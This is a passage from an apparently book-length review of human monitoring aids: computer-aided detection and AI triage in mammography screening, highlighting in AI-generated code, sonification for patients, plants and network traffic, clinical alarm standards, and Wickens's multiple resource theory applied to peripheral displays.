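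Early tests seemed to support highlighting. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* describes a 2003 test in which 19 radiologists read 120 earlier mammograms that had originally passed as normal, including 31 cases in which cancer had appeared before the next screening. With CAD, 17 of the radiologists found more of these cancers, but all 19 also recalled more women for further examination.

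In 2007, Joshua Fenton and colleagues found a similar pattern in ordinary practice. They studied 43 American screening centres, seven of which had introduced CAD. At those seven, false alarms and biopsies clearly increased, while hits rose slightly, by an amount that could easily have been due to chance.

Lehman and colleagues later compared digital mammograms read by 271 radiologists, about 496,000 with CAD and 130,000 without it, and found no benefit from CAD on any measure. The d′ formula given earlier makes the three sets of results comparable.

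| Study | Reading | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 test | Without CAD | 32.2% | 16.9% | 0.5 |
| | With CAD | 42.1% | 23.9% | 0.5 |
| Fenton and colleagues | Before CAD | 80.4% | 9.8% | 2.1 |
| | After CAD | 84.0% | 12.8% | 2.1 |
| Lehman and colleagues | Without CAD | 87.3% | 8.6% | 2.5 |
| | With CAD | 85.3% | 8.4% | 2.4 |

In the first two studies, CAD made radiologists more willing to recall women but no better at telling cancer from healthy tissue. They could have achieved the same result without CAD by lowering their criterion for recall. These d′ values are rough because they come from pooled rates. Fenton's and Lehman's teams did more detailed analyses, and both found significantly lower accuracy with CAD.

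The number of false marks helps explain this. Lehman and colleagues calculate that, at best, CAD would reveal one extra cancer per 1,000 women, along with 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. If each takes five seconds to dismiss, 3,000 false marks would take a radiologist more than four hours per extra cancer. The one useful mark also looks much like the thousands of others that the radiologist has learned to dismiss.

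Among 107 radiologists who read some images with CAD and some without, the hit rate was 83.3 percent with CAD and 89.6 percent without. Lehman and colleagues urge caution because this result comes from a subgroup, but it would make sense if radiologists paid less attention to places that CAD had left unmarked.

### When CAD misses a cancer

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues tested this possibility in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004). A British trial with 50 readers had found that CAD had no average effect on hits or false alarms. But the software missed only about 16 cancers in that trial, too few to show how readers behave when it fails.

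Alberdi and colleagues therefore assembled 60 cases, 30 of them cancers, and deliberately included 20 cancers that CAD missed. CAD put no marks on nine of these and marked only the wrong places on the other eleven. Twenty readers saw the cases with CAD, and 19 others saw them without it. The table shows the share of correct decisions.

| Type of case | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 81% | 90% |
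| Cancer, marked in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy, with marks | 92% | 87% |
| Healthy, no marks | 94% | 88% |

Readers with CAD found less than half as many of the unmarked cancers as readers without it. Some of these cancers may have been impossible for anyone to see, but after Alberdi and colleagues excluded six that experts thought undetectable, readers with CAD still found 33 percent of the rest, compared with 54 percent for readers without it.

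The experiment did not randomly assign readers to use CAD, which is a weakness. The CAD group also recalled fewer of the correctly marked cancers, so its members may have been more reluctant to recall anyone. That reluctance could explain a gap of around 9 points, but is unlikely to explain one of 25.

Readers may have stopped searching early when they saw no marks, or they may have noticed something ambiguous and taken the missing mark as a sign that it was harmless. Alberdi and colleagues think both are possible, and point out that the second can be rational. Earlier evaluations had found that CAD marks 90 percent of cancers, and in this set it left 27 percent of healthy cases blank. At those rates, a mark is only weak evidence of cancer, because 73 percent of healthy cases also have marks. A blank image, however, is 2.7 times as likely if the woman is healthy as if she has cancer. A tool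 meant to draw attention to suspicious spots is then more useful as reassurance, which is dangerous when the tool misses a cancer.

The readers had little chance of noticing that CAD was failing. Ten of the 20 returned a questionnaire afterwards. Four of the ten thought CAD had missed the usual proportion of cancers, and five found its marks more useful than before because fewer were distracting.

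### The MASAI trial

Newer software is trained on large collections of mammograms with known outcomes, and its marks are much more accurate. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe the largest test of it, a Swedish randomized trial called MASAI, in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial assigned 105,934 women to either AI-supported screening or standard double reading, in which two radiologists look at every examination.

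In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The software also marked suspicious places in examinations that scored 8 or higher. The radiologists saw the risk score from the start, but saw the marks only when they turned them on at the end of the reading. The trial therefore combined marking with ranking, without removing any examinations from human review.

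Results on interval cancers, those that appeared between screenings, took longer to collect. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report them in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*.

| | AI-supported | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
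| Healthy women recalled | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Hit rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False-alarm rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Unlike the old CAD, AI-supported screening found more cancers without raising the false-alarm rate. By the usual formula, d′ rose from about 2.8 to 3.0. The 12 percent drop in interval cancers could be chance, since the confidence interval runs from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. That range does exclude the 20 percent increase the researchers had set in advance as the most they would accept.

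The higher hit rate needs careful interpretation because screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only about 11 fewer appeared later (the rates imply about 82 interval cancers, versus 93 in the other group). Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers to find. The next screening would probably have caught some of the extra ones, and a few might never have caused harm. Early detection is the more likely explanation for most of them, because most were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and there was no increase in the lowest-grade cancers still confined to the milk ducts.

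### Where the saved readings came from

AI-supported screening needed 48,444 (44 percent) fewer readings. In the AI group, two radiologists read the 3,800 examinations with a score of 10. Another 368 had no score, usually because the software had failed, and got the standard double reading. The remaining examinations, about 48,900, had one reader instead of two, which accounts for the entire reduction. The reduction was slightly smaller than 48,900 mostly because the AI group was slightly larger and had a few more meetings about difficult cases.

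The marks could not have reduced the number of readings, because radiologists see them only while reading an image. Most of the skipped second readings were of images without marks. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023), the trial's interim report, gives the scores for the first 39,996 women in the AI group. Of the examinations with a single reader, 83 percent had scores of 7 or below, for which the software showed no marks.

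The marks could still have made each reading shorter or longer, but the trial didn't time them. Lång and colleagues assume a pace of 50 examinations an hour. At that pace, an hour of reading would have covered 43 women with AI support and 24 without. Each reading with AI could have taken about 80 percent longer before this advantage disappeared.

Another experiment suggests marks make little difference to speed. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, describes a study in which radiologists took 149 seconds per case with AI support and 146 without. The support raised their hit rate from 83 to 86 percent and lowered false alarms from 23 to 21 percent.

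The reason radiologists detected more cancers is harder to identify. The marks may have helped, but so may the risk scores, which the researchers hoped would make radiologists more suspicious of high-risk images and less suspicious of the rest. Radiologists also had instructions to recall women with the top 1 percent of scores unless the finding was obviously false. They recalled only 39 percent of this group, so they did not follow the software blindly.

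The Korean study AI-STREAM comes closer to isolating the effect of the marks, because one radiologist read each examination whether or not AI was helping. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that the study found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.01 without, with no significant change in recalls. Marks of this quality therefore probably help radiologists find cancers, but the large saving in labour came from deciding which images needed a second reader.

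### The images with low scores

In MASAI, a cancer that the software overlooked was usually left unmarked and read by one radiologist instead of two. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that, in Norwegian data, the version of Transpara used in MASAI gave its top score to 87 percent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 45 percent of interval cancers, which two radiologists had not found. More than half of the interval cancers would therefore have gone to just one radiologist in MASAI. Many of these were probably invisible at the time. Lång and colleagues cite studies in which 20 to 30 percent of interval cancers showed highly suspicious signs on the earlier image.

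Interval cancers did not increase in MASAI, so there is no sign that this drawback outweighed the benefits. Detection of one type of cancer could still have worsened without raising the total. Radiologists found 31 lobular cancers, which can be subtle on a mammogram, in the AI group and 40 in the control group. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, and an earlier study did not find that lobular cancers get lower scores.

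In the interim data, leaving the low-risk examinations (scores of 1 to 7) unread would have cut the AI group's remaining readings by about two-thirds and missed 6 of the 244 cancers found. Radiologists found those six among 30,464 examinations, or about one per 5,000. At 50 examinations an hour, each took about 100 hours of reading to find.

But radiologists found those six after seeing a low score. If the score made them less attentive, the true number is higher. A trial that shows readers the scores therefore can't reliably measure what would be lost by removing the low-scoring images.

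### Highlighting in AI-written text and code

People who check AI-written work face a similar search, and designers have tried marking the passages most likely to be wrong. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had 30 programmers use code suggestions from an AI model. One version highlighted words that the model had given a low probability. Another highlighted words that a separate model predicted a programmer would edit.

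The second kind helped programmers finish faster and make more targeted edits, while the first was no better than having no highlights. A language model may give a low probability to a harmless variable name because many other names would do, and a high probability to a common mistake. Highlights based on these probabilities can therefore produce false marks, as early CAD did, and miss real mistakes. The gains in speed don't show how many errors programmers missed in the code that wasn't highlighted.

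Highlighting improved accuracy more clearly in a study by Sofia Spatharioti and colleagues (2023), in which people used an AI search tool to compare cars. Participants often accepted the tool's wrong answers, but colouring the figures by the model's confidence made them considerably more likely to notice the errors.

The effect of a highlight also depends on what it means to the reader. In *HoT*, Tin Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had a model highlight the facts in its answer that came from the question. People with little time then recognized correct answers faster and more accurately, but they were also more likely to believe wrong ones. These highlights marked support rather than doubt, and they seem to have made people more willing to accept any answer.

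In 2024, OpenAI tested CriticGPT, a model trained to write comments pointing out bugs in code. In more than 60 percent of comparisons, other reviewers preferred critiques by people who used the model to critiques by people working alone. People using the model also reported fewer imaginary bugs than the model did by itself. This is good evidence for having a person check the model's comments, though a preferred critique can still omit a bug that neither the person nor the model noticed.

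### Reducing the cost

Showing the software's confidence in each mark helps people choose which marks to check first. In MASAI, radiologists saw a score from 1 to 98 beside each marked place. These scores don't help people find problems the software missed, because those problems have no marks. A designer could shade every passage by its estimated risk and use a separate pattern for passages the software can't assess. Readers could then distinguish passages that passed a check from those that were never checked.

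Another remedy is to hide the marks until the person has looked. Telling people to look first may not be enough. Alberdi's readers were told to, but the printout with the marks was beside them from the start. In MASAI, the radiologist had to turn the marks on. A stricter version makes people record a decision before they see the software's output. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that such steps reduced overreliance on AI advice compared with explaining it, although people liked the most effective designs least.

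Highlights don't shorten the search if the reader checks everything before seeing them. In the 200-sentence report, the full check still takes 33 minutes, and reviewing the highlights adds to that. The highlights then serve as a second opinion, which can raise the hit rate.

A third arrangement keeps the person and the software independent. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that in ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, radiologists read without seeing the AI's result, and a case that either had flagged could go to a joint discussion. One radiologist plus AI found about 4 percent more cancers than two radiologists, though the difference could be due to chance. This arrangement needs only one radiologist for the first reading instead of two, and the AI's marks don't affect where that radiologist looks.

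A team can plant known cases in normal work to learn how its own reviewers treat unmarked problems, which none of these arrangements reveals. Airports do this with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and notifies the screener afterwards. OpenAI tested CriticGPT partly on code in which contractors had planted bugs.

The planted cases have to include some that the software fails to mark, or the test will measure only whether people respond to marks. They also need to resemble real problems, which is difficult for faults nobody has seen yet.

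In Alberdi's experiment, marks lowered the hit rate on unmarked problems from 46 to 21 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop that large, a team would need about 55 unmarked test cases with the marks switched on and 55 with them off. This would take 11 weeks if the team reviewed 1,000 logs a week and ten of them were test cases. If one real log in a hundred is bad, the test cases also double the share of bad logs, which may make reviewers more alert than usual.

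The MASAI team can study the question without planting anything. Kristina Lång, who leads the trial, told AuntMinnie in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that her team is running the same software on the control group's images. The radiologists who read those images never saw a score, so the comparison may show how many cancers people find in low-scoring images when they haven't been told that the risk is low.

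## Can people monitor by ear while doing something else?

Highlighting, like the other displays described so far, mainly helps people who are looking at the screen. An anaesthetist putting in a breathing tube is looking at the patient's throat, and a security analyst writing up one attack isn't watching for the next, but both can still listen.

Rauterberg (1998) notes in *About the importance of auditory alarms during the operation of a plant* that people have to point their eyes at something to see it, but they hear sound from every direction and cannot close their ears. People also quickly notice when a steady sound changes, as a driver does when the engine starts to knock, and listening interferes less with reading than a second thing to read would. According to *Using sonification*, pilots in a 1945 experiment learned to fly by sound in only an hour. They heard a turn as a sweep from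 one side to the other, tilt as a change in pitch, and speed as the rate of a "putt putt" noise.

### Kinds of sound

Designers can choose between several kinds of sound, which differ in how much they convey and how much the listener has to learn first.

| Sound | How it works | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Starts when a reading crosses a limit | Beeping when blood pressure is too low | Gives no information before the limit |
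| Auditory icon | An everyday sound that suggests the event | Splashing for a coolant leak | Many events have no obvious sound |
| Earcon | A short musical pattern with an assigned meaning | Three rising notes for a finished backup | The listener has to learn the code |
| Speeded-up speech (spearcon) | A spoken phrase played so fast that it barely sounds like words | "Heart rate high" in half a second | It works in only one language |
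| Continuous sonification | Plays all the time and changes with the data | A beep on every heartbeat | It can tire or annoy people |

An alarm works by interrupting. Sanderson (2006), in *The multimodal world of medical monitoring displays*, discusses the danger that a display will capture an anaesthetist's attention when she needs it elsewhere. A continuous sound gives her more choice about when to listen. She can check it without turning her head, and she may hear a reading drift towards its limit before an alarm would go off.

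### Turning numbers into sound

To make a continuous sonification, a designer assigns each measurement to a property of the sound. Pitch and tempo suit quantities that rise and fall. Timbre, the quality that distinguishes a clarinet from a piano playing the same note, is better for categories, such as which machine the sound represents.

Pitch takes some care, because people hear equal ratios of frequency as equal steps. The step from 200 to 400 hertz sounds as large as the step from 400 to 800. A semitone, the smallest step on a piano, multiplies the frequency by 2^(1/12), or about 1.06. If equal changes in the data are to sound equal, the designer needs

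frequency = f₀ × 2^(k(x − x₀)/12),

where f₀ is the frequency that represents a reference value x₀, and k is the number of semitones for each unit of data.

The designer also has to decide how many pitches to use. *ST Elevation Sonification of a 12-Lead ECG* describes using sound to convey a change in the heart's electrical trace that can indicate a heart attack. Clinicians preferred five pitch levels because they found three too coarse and a continuous scale too variable to follow. Their preference doesn't show how many heart attacks they would catch with each option.

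### The pulse oximeter

Anaesthetists have worked with one continuous sonification for decades. The pulse oximeter, usually a clip that shines light through a fingertip, measures heart rate and oxygen saturation, the percentage of the blood's haemoglobin that is carrying oxygen. *Are Anesthesiology Providers Good Guessers?* describes how the device's beeps follow the heartbeat and fall in pitch when the saturation falls.

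If a manufacturer represents a saturation of 100 percent with an 880-hertz tone and lowers the tone by half a semitone for each percentage point below 100, the frequency in hertz is 880 × 2^((saturation − 100)/24).

| Heart rate per minute | Oxygen saturation | Time between beeps | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 98% | 0.83 seconds | 831 hertz |
| 72 | 90% | 0.83 seconds | 659 hertz |
| 120 | 98% | 0.50 seconds | 831 hertz |
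| 50 | 80% | 1.20 seconds | 494 hertz |

On this scale, a fall in saturation from 98 to 90 percent lowers the tone by four semitones, which is easy to hear if it happens within a few beats. Recognising 90 percent from a single beep is much harder. Morris and Mohacsi found in 2005 that anaesthetists could usually tell which way the saturation had moved but were poor at judging its value. Few people can identify a note without another to compare it with, and a slow decline provides no recent high note. Manufacturers also use different scales, so the same pitch can mean different saturations on different machines.

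Penelope Sanderson, a human factors researcher at the University of Queensland, and her colleagues tried to make the important values easier to recognize. In a 2017 laboratory study led by Estelle Paterson, non-clinicians did arithmetic in background noise while listening for the saturation to enter or leave a target range. They identified 57 percent of these transitions correctly with the usual changing pitch and an alarm. Two other versions also used tremolo (a rapid wavering in loudness) and a brighter tone to mark values outside the range. Accuracy rose to 83 percent with one and 96 percent with the other.

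The enhancements help because the listener only has to notice that the tone has changed character, instead of remembering a pitch. They work for boundaries chosen in advance, so a listener who wants to know whether the saturation is 88 or 86 percent still has to look at the number.

### Listening to breathing

In earlier work from 2004, Marcus Watson and Sanderson asked whether a sound could convey a patient's breathing as the oximeter's sound conveys blood oxygen. Their patent, *Method and means of physiological monitoring using sonification*, describes a system with sensors for exhaled carbon dioxide and gas flow. A pure tone is higher when the patient inhales and lower when they exhale, so the listener can hear the breathing rate. In the version they developed, bigger breaths are louder, and the carbon dioxide level shifts the pitch.

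Three experiments used simulated patients. The first compared several versions of the sound to find one that worked. The second showed that expertise affected how well people used the sound, and that some apparent differences between the sounds came from a shift in the listeners' criterion.

The third experiment is the most relevant because anaesthetists monitored the patient while doing other tasks. With the sound, they stayed highly aware of the patient's state and did the other tasks better than when they relied on a visual display. This matters to designers because improving monitoring entirely at the expense of other work would only shift the person's attention. But the patients were simulated, and in an operating theatre the sound would compete with conversation, suction pumps and alarms.

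More recent medical studies have tested whether sound helps with diagnosis. In *Electrocardiogram sonification accelerates detection of ST elevation myocardial infarction*, a randomized simulation, medical students identified heart attacks faster with sound than with the visual trace alone. In *Auditory Discrimination of Parametrically Sonified EEG Signals in Alzheimer's Disease* (2026), untrained listeners sorted recordings of brain activity into those from Alzheimer's patients and those from healthy people, and were right 76 percent of the time (a d′ of about 1.4 if their errors were evenly split). The sound clearly carries information about the disease, but listening was their main task, so the results don't show how well they would do while attending to something else.

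### Factories

William Gaver and colleagues made an influential early attempt to sonify a whole plant. Their ARKola simulation modeled a soft-drink bottling factory in which each machine had its own everyday sound, such as clanking bottles. *Effective sounds in complex systems* (1991) reports how people ran the plant together, with and without the sounds. The team had the impression that the sounds helped people notice problems and hear the separate machines as one process. People also enjoyed the work more with the sounds on. However, the team did not measure how many faults people detected.

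Gaver and his colleagues also noticed two problems. The sound of breaking bottles was so compelling that people sometimes rushed to stop it and neglected something more serious. And when a machine ran out of supplies, its sound stopped, which people could easily miss among the other sounds.

Rauterberg pointed out that ARKola had produced only impressions, and ran a small experiment of his own. Eight computer science students each ran a simulated assembly line twice for 20 minutes, once with sounds and once without. The screen showed only about half of the plant at a time. Each kind of breakdown had its own sound.

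| | With sound | Without sound |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity score | 70 | 65 |
| Status reports requested | 17 | 23 |
| Correct repairs | 36 | 36 |
| Incorrect repairs | 16 | 9 |

Productivity was about 8 percent higher with sound (p = 0.05). The number of correct repairs was the same, so the students probably gained by making them sooner. With sound, they tended to check the control station once and then go through the plant, listening for the faults that remained. Without it, they had to go back to the control station to find out what was wrong. A list of faults visible anywhere in the plant might have helped just as much. The increase in incorrect repairs with sound could be due to chance (p = 0.18), but with only eight people it could also be a real effect.

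Hildebrandt, Hermann and Rinderle-Ma (2016), in *Continuous Sonification Enhances Adequacy of Interactions in Peripheral Process Monitoring*, came closer to testing background monitoring. They had 18 people solve arithmetic problems as their main task while looking after a simulated production line. Each person tried three arrangements: a visual display alone, the display with sound alerts, and the display with a continuous forest soundscape. In an example of the system from Bielefeld University's *The sound of chirping birds*, a shipping station's sound grows louder as finished products back up there, so a worker can have them loaded before the line stops.

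People monitored the line significantly better with the soundscape than with either alternative. The effect on their arithmetic was not statistically significant. They solved an average of 125 problems with the soundscape, 127 with the alerts and 131 with the display alone, according to *Supplementary Material Part A* (2016), and 18 people are too few to rule out a loss of about 5 percent relative to the display alone. The supplement also counts how often people serviced a machine only after it had stopped, which was on 4 of 65 occasions with the display alone, 3 of 61 with the alerts and 1 of 56 with the soundscape. The rate was lowest with the soundscape, but there were too few late reactions to establish a difference between the three.

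All three arrangements included some monitoring, and there was no session of arithmetic alone to compare them with. The experiment therefore can't show how much attention the production line took in total, which is needed to calculate the system-hours watched per hour of human attention.

### Network traffic

Network engineers have long experimented with sound. Vickers's *Sonification for Process Monitoring* describes Peep, a system from 2000 that represented a network's state with recordings of natural sounds. Evidence that such systems help anyone find an attack took longer to appear. In one earlier study, 21 security practitioners listened to a prototype and rated how useful it might be, so the study measured only their opinions.

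In *Hearing Attacks in Network Data*, Axon, Happa and colleagues (2019) measured attack detection. Their software turns packets, the small units in which data crosses a network, into musical notes.

| Property of the traffic | Property of the sound |
|---|---|
| Number of packets per second | Tempo |
| Size of the packet | Length of the note |
| Incoming or outgoing | Left or right speaker |
| Sender's address, receiver's address, receiver's port | Low, medium or high pitch |
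| Common or unusual address or port | Harmonious or dissonant note |
| Type of traffic | Instrument |

During a denial-of-service attack, in which many machines flood a network to overwhelm it, the listener hears more dissonant low notes on the clarinet. A port scan, in which an attacker tries one entry point after another, produces dissonant high notes. If someone copies files out of the network, a piano plays from the right-hand speaker. When the network loses its connection, the music thins out and stops.

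Thirty computer science and security researchers at Oxford listened to recordings that each contained these four events, and clicked a mouse when they heard something wrong. Before training, they detected 110 of 120 events. After training, they detected all 120 and named 114 correctly. On average, they recognized the three attacks in 2.4 to 3 seconds and the lost connection in 6.4 seconds. Nine of the 30 missed the lost connection before training. As in ARKola, people found it harder to notice a sound stopping than a new one starting.

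The hit rate leaves out false alarms, which were a problem even after training. Fifteen percent of clicks came when nothing was wrong, or about 20 or more false clicks among the 30 people. If each recording lasted three minutes, each listener would raise about 13 false alarms an hour, or over 100 in an eight-hour shift. Among listeners without musical training, 24 percent of clicks were false, compared with 10 percent among the others, although Axon and colleagues found no significant effect of musical experience overall.

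The test was also easier than real work. Each attack began about 20 seconds after the previous one ended, whereas real attacks can be days apart, and the listeners had nothing else to do. The test had no comparison group using a visual display. Axon and colleagues mention an experiment by Vincent Mancuso and colleagues in which people searched recorded traffic for particular packets, and adding sound did not help them.

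A system like this turns only a small fraction of network traffic into sound. The simulated network carried 4,500 packets a second, so a listener who hears ten notes a second would hear one packet in 450. The software favours packets with unusual addresses or ports but never examines their contents, so malware that arrives from a familiar address through a familiar port produces a harmonious note.

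### When several sounds play at once

Axon's team also played each listener two attacks at the same time. Twenty-four of the 30 realized that there were two, but only 16 identified both. Five of the six who heard only one attack were among the ten listeners given the denial-of-service attack with the port scan. Those two attacks both produce dissonant notes on the same instrument and differ mainly in pitch. Listeners had much less trouble with the pairings that included the piano.

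Loud sounds can also mask quieter ones, especially at similar frequencies. Gaver's team reduced masking by spreading the sounds across high and low pitches and leaving gaps in them. Rauterberg's plant could have as many as 38 sounds active at once, so he also reduced masking, by playing half-second slices of them in turn. But listeners heard about five to ten different sounds a minute, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone can follow 38.

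Researchers have also tried to avoid overlap when monitoring several patients by playing the sounds one after another. This has the same problem as Senders's dials, because the listener gets information about only one patient at a time. If nine patients each have a one-second sound, the listener hears about each patient once every nine seconds, and adding patients lengthens the wait.

### Why hospitals are changing their alarm melodies

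Medical alarms show what happens when designers ignore these limits. The international safety standard IEC 60601-1-8 reserved short melodies for eight kinds of problem, including heart, breathing, temperature and drug delivery problems. Each high-priority melody had five notes, grouped as three and then two. The heart alarm was C–E–G, G–C, and the temperature alarm was C–D–E, F–G. They all had the same rhythm, and manufacturers generally gave them the same tone quality too.

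*Making It Easier to Listen to Clinical Alarms* (Edworthy, 2023) reports that nobody had tested the melodies on listeners before they became part of the standard. They proved hard to learn and remember, particularly for people without musical experience, and impossible to tell apart when two sounded together. In another study, people learned a random set of sounds with no connection to their meanings more easily than the melodies.

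Judy Edworthy, a psychologist at the University of Plymouth, led the work on replacements. Her team compared the old melodies with four new sets of alarm sounds, two of which used auditory icons, such as a heartbeat for the heart alarm. People named the icons correctly at least 80 percent of the time after a single hearing, but still struggled with the melodies after ten rounds.

The icons were also easier to locate, which matters on a ward with several beds. In a ring of eight loudspeakers, listeners pointed to the right one 90 percent of the time when they had no other task. This fell to 75 percent when they were doing arithmetic in the noise of an intensive care unit, about the same as with the old melodies in silence and with no second task. Icons contain a wider range of frequencies than simple tones, so listeners have more to compare between their two ears.

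Anaesthetists and nurses then learned four alarms, half of the participants as melodies and half as icons, and took part in a 20-minute patient simulation. The icon group identified the alarms faster and more accurately, and reported less frustration. Because the old melodies were such a weak baseline, the comparison with the other new sets is better evidence that icons are a good choice. Edworthy also cites a later study in which people had much more trouble telling icons apart when they sounded alike, so using an everyday sound is not enough by itself.

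In an amendment, the IEC (2020), which publishes the standard, introduced auditory icons and a "pointer", a short added sound that helps people tell where the icons are coming from. The standard's contents still list the reserved melodies, and hospitals keep equipment for years, so staff will probably hear both melodies and icons for some time. Even with better sounds, staff still have to check for false alarms. A nurse who can tell at once that an alarm concerns oxygen still has to find out whether the sensor has slipped.

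### Listening for a whole shift

A sound that people find useful for 20 minutes may be unbearable after eight hours. The designers of the heart-trace sonification considered dissonant notes, which would convey more urgency, but chose more pleasant ones because an ambulance crew might have to listen all the way to the hospital without being able to do anything. *A Perceptual Study of Sound Ecology in Peripheral Sonification* tested sounds for monitoring 3D printing. People seemed to find natural sounds less intrusive and did better at their main task with them. Brewster added sounds to scrollbars, buttons and windows and found that performance improved with no more annoyance, but those sounds came in response to the user's own actions. Axon and colleagues left the fatigue of continuous listening for later work, and Rauterberg's sessions were too short to reveal it.

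Sound also disappears once it has played. Someone who returns from a ten-minute break can read a trend graph of those ten minutes in a few seconds, but would need a recording and another ten minutes to hear what she missed. Playing the recording at double speed would halve the time, but it would also raise the pitch by an octave unless software corrected it, and a saturation of 76 percent would then sound like 100 on the oximeter scale above. Even with the pitch corrected, a heart rate of 60 would sound like 120. In the experiment by Hildebrandt and colleagues, the soundscape came with the visual display, so people who heard something change could look up to check what it was.

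## How much can be taken in at a glance?

Someone reading a screen may notice a light come on beside it without looking away, but to read a number there, they have to stop and look over. Designers of status lights and dashboard tiles rely on this difference, one of several that the psychologist Christopher Wickens tried to explain with multiple resource theory.

### Multiple resource theory

Psychologists once treated attention as a single channel that handles one thing at a time. In 1973 Daniel Kahneman described it as a pool of mental effort that people can divide between tasks. But a single pool doesn't explain why people drive better while listening to the news than while reading it. After comparing more than 50 experiments, Wickens proposed that people have several pools, and that two tasks interfere less when they draw on different ones. Wickens's *Multiple Resources and Mental Workload*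 distinguishes the pools along four dimensions.

| Dimension | The two sides | A pair of activities that combine fairly well |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Perceiving and thinking, or responding | Searching a screen and holding a lever steady |
| Code | Spatial or verbal | Following a curve in the road and repeating a phone number |
| Sense | Sight or hearing | Watching a dial and listening for a tone |
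| Kind of vision | Focal or ambient | Reading a road sign and staying in lane |

People use focal vision, mostly at the centre of gaze (the fovea), to recognize letters and other fine detail. Ambient vision covers the whole visual field, and they use it to sense movement and keep their bearings, for instance when they walk down a corridor while reading a phone.

A second task adds load even when it uses a different pool of mental resources. Looking and listening share some perceptual capacity, and someone who hears speech while reading has to process two sets of words.

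### Scoring a pair of tasks

In the simplest version of Wickens's model, an analyst rates each task as automatic (0), easy (1) or difficult (2) and adds the ratings. The analyst then adds a point for each dimension, out of four, on which the tasks compete. The total ranges from 0 to 8.

Horrey and Wickens, in *Multiple Resource Modeling of Task Interference in Vehicle Control*, use a finer version with eight resources: focal and ambient vision, spatial and verbal hearing, spatial and verbal thinking, and spatial and verbal responses. The analyst rates how much of each resource a task needs, and the sum for both tasks is the total demand. A matrix then gives a conflict value for every pair of resources, from 0 for perfect sharing to 1 for two things nobody can do at once, such as speaking two answers. Two uses of focal vision score 0.8. The analyst adds up the values for every pairing of a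 resource that one task uses with a resource that the other uses, and

interference = total demand + conflict,

after putting the two scores on a common scale.

Suppose a reviewer is reading one agent's log, which takes one unit each of focal vision and verbal thinking, when a second agent finishes its work. The reviewer could find this out in four ways.

| Signal | Resources it needs | Total demand | Conflict with reading |
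|---|---|---|---|
| Text on another screen | Focal vision, verbal thinking | 4 | 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.8 = 2.6 |
| Spoken sentence | Verbal hearing, verbal thinking | 4 | 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.7 + 0.8 = 2.4 |
| Light at the edge of vision | Ambient vision | 3 | 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3 |
| Plain tone | Spatial (non-verbal) hearing | 3 | 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 |

Speaking a message instead of displaying it as text barely helps a person who is already reading, because both versions require verbal thinking. Replacing the words with a light helps much more, but the light conflicts little with reading only if the reviewer knows at once what it means. If they have to work it out, which adds a unit of spatial thinking, the conflict doubles to 2.6.

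These values are rough. The matrix lists less conflict between focal vision and verbal thinking (0.5) than between focal vision and spatial thinking (0.7), which is odd because people read with focal vision. Swapping the values for focal and ambient vision changes the scores in the table but not their order.

Horrey and Wickens tested the model on 25 people who drove a simulator while reading back strings of 4, 7 or 10 digits. The digits appeared low on the windscreen or near the middle console, or came through the speakers. The model explained 98 percent of the variation in how much the digit task slowed drivers' responses to hazards. But that figure rests on only three averages, and a straight line would fit three random points that well about one time in eleven. The model also explained 85 percent of the variation in response times to the digits, which is better evidence because it covers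 nine combinations of road and display.

The model explained 2 percent of the variance in lane keeping. Horrey and Wickens think that drivers prioritized steering and let the other tasks suffer. Wickens adds that people can hold a lane with ambient vision while glancing down, which this version of the model did not represent well. Both explanations are plausible, but they were proposed after the result was known.

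### Displays at the edge of vision

The theory supports displays that people can use without looking directly at them. Sarter's *Graded and Multimodal Interruption Cueing* describes ambient displays, which show background activity through small changes in light, sound or movement around the user. In *Peripheral Airspeed Indication for Manual Approach*, Caron, van Paassen and colleagues (2025) set one up in a flight simulator, using an off-the-shelf light bar to show speed errors at the edge of the pilot's view. Pilots landing by eye normally have to switch between the view outside and the airspeed reading.

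In peripheral vision, people notice movement and changes in brightness better than changes in colour or shape. A tile that turns from green to red at constant brightness is therefore easy to miss unless the viewer is looking straight at it.

Nikolic and Sarter tested peripheral displays on a common cockpit problem. An autopilot can change mode without a command from the pilot, for instance when it reaches a limit its designers set. A small indicator shows the new mode, but pilots often don't look at it. In the experiment, instructor pilots flew a desktop simulator with the standard indicator, a more conspicuous version of it, or a coloured strip along the bottom of both monitors.

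Sarter's *Multimodal Communication In Support of Coordinative Functions in Human-Machine Teams* reports that pilots detected significantly more mode changes with either of the new displays. They also responded faster, and neither their flying nor their detection of other aircraft suffered. The colour of the signal showed which of two changes had occurred. Pilots misidentified only one of the 576 changes presented this way, but they still missed a considerable number altogether. A follow-up experiment partly explained the misses by showing that people detect a peripheral signal less often against a moving background of similar colour. Cockpit screens usually have such a background, and so does a dashboard on which many tiles keep updating.

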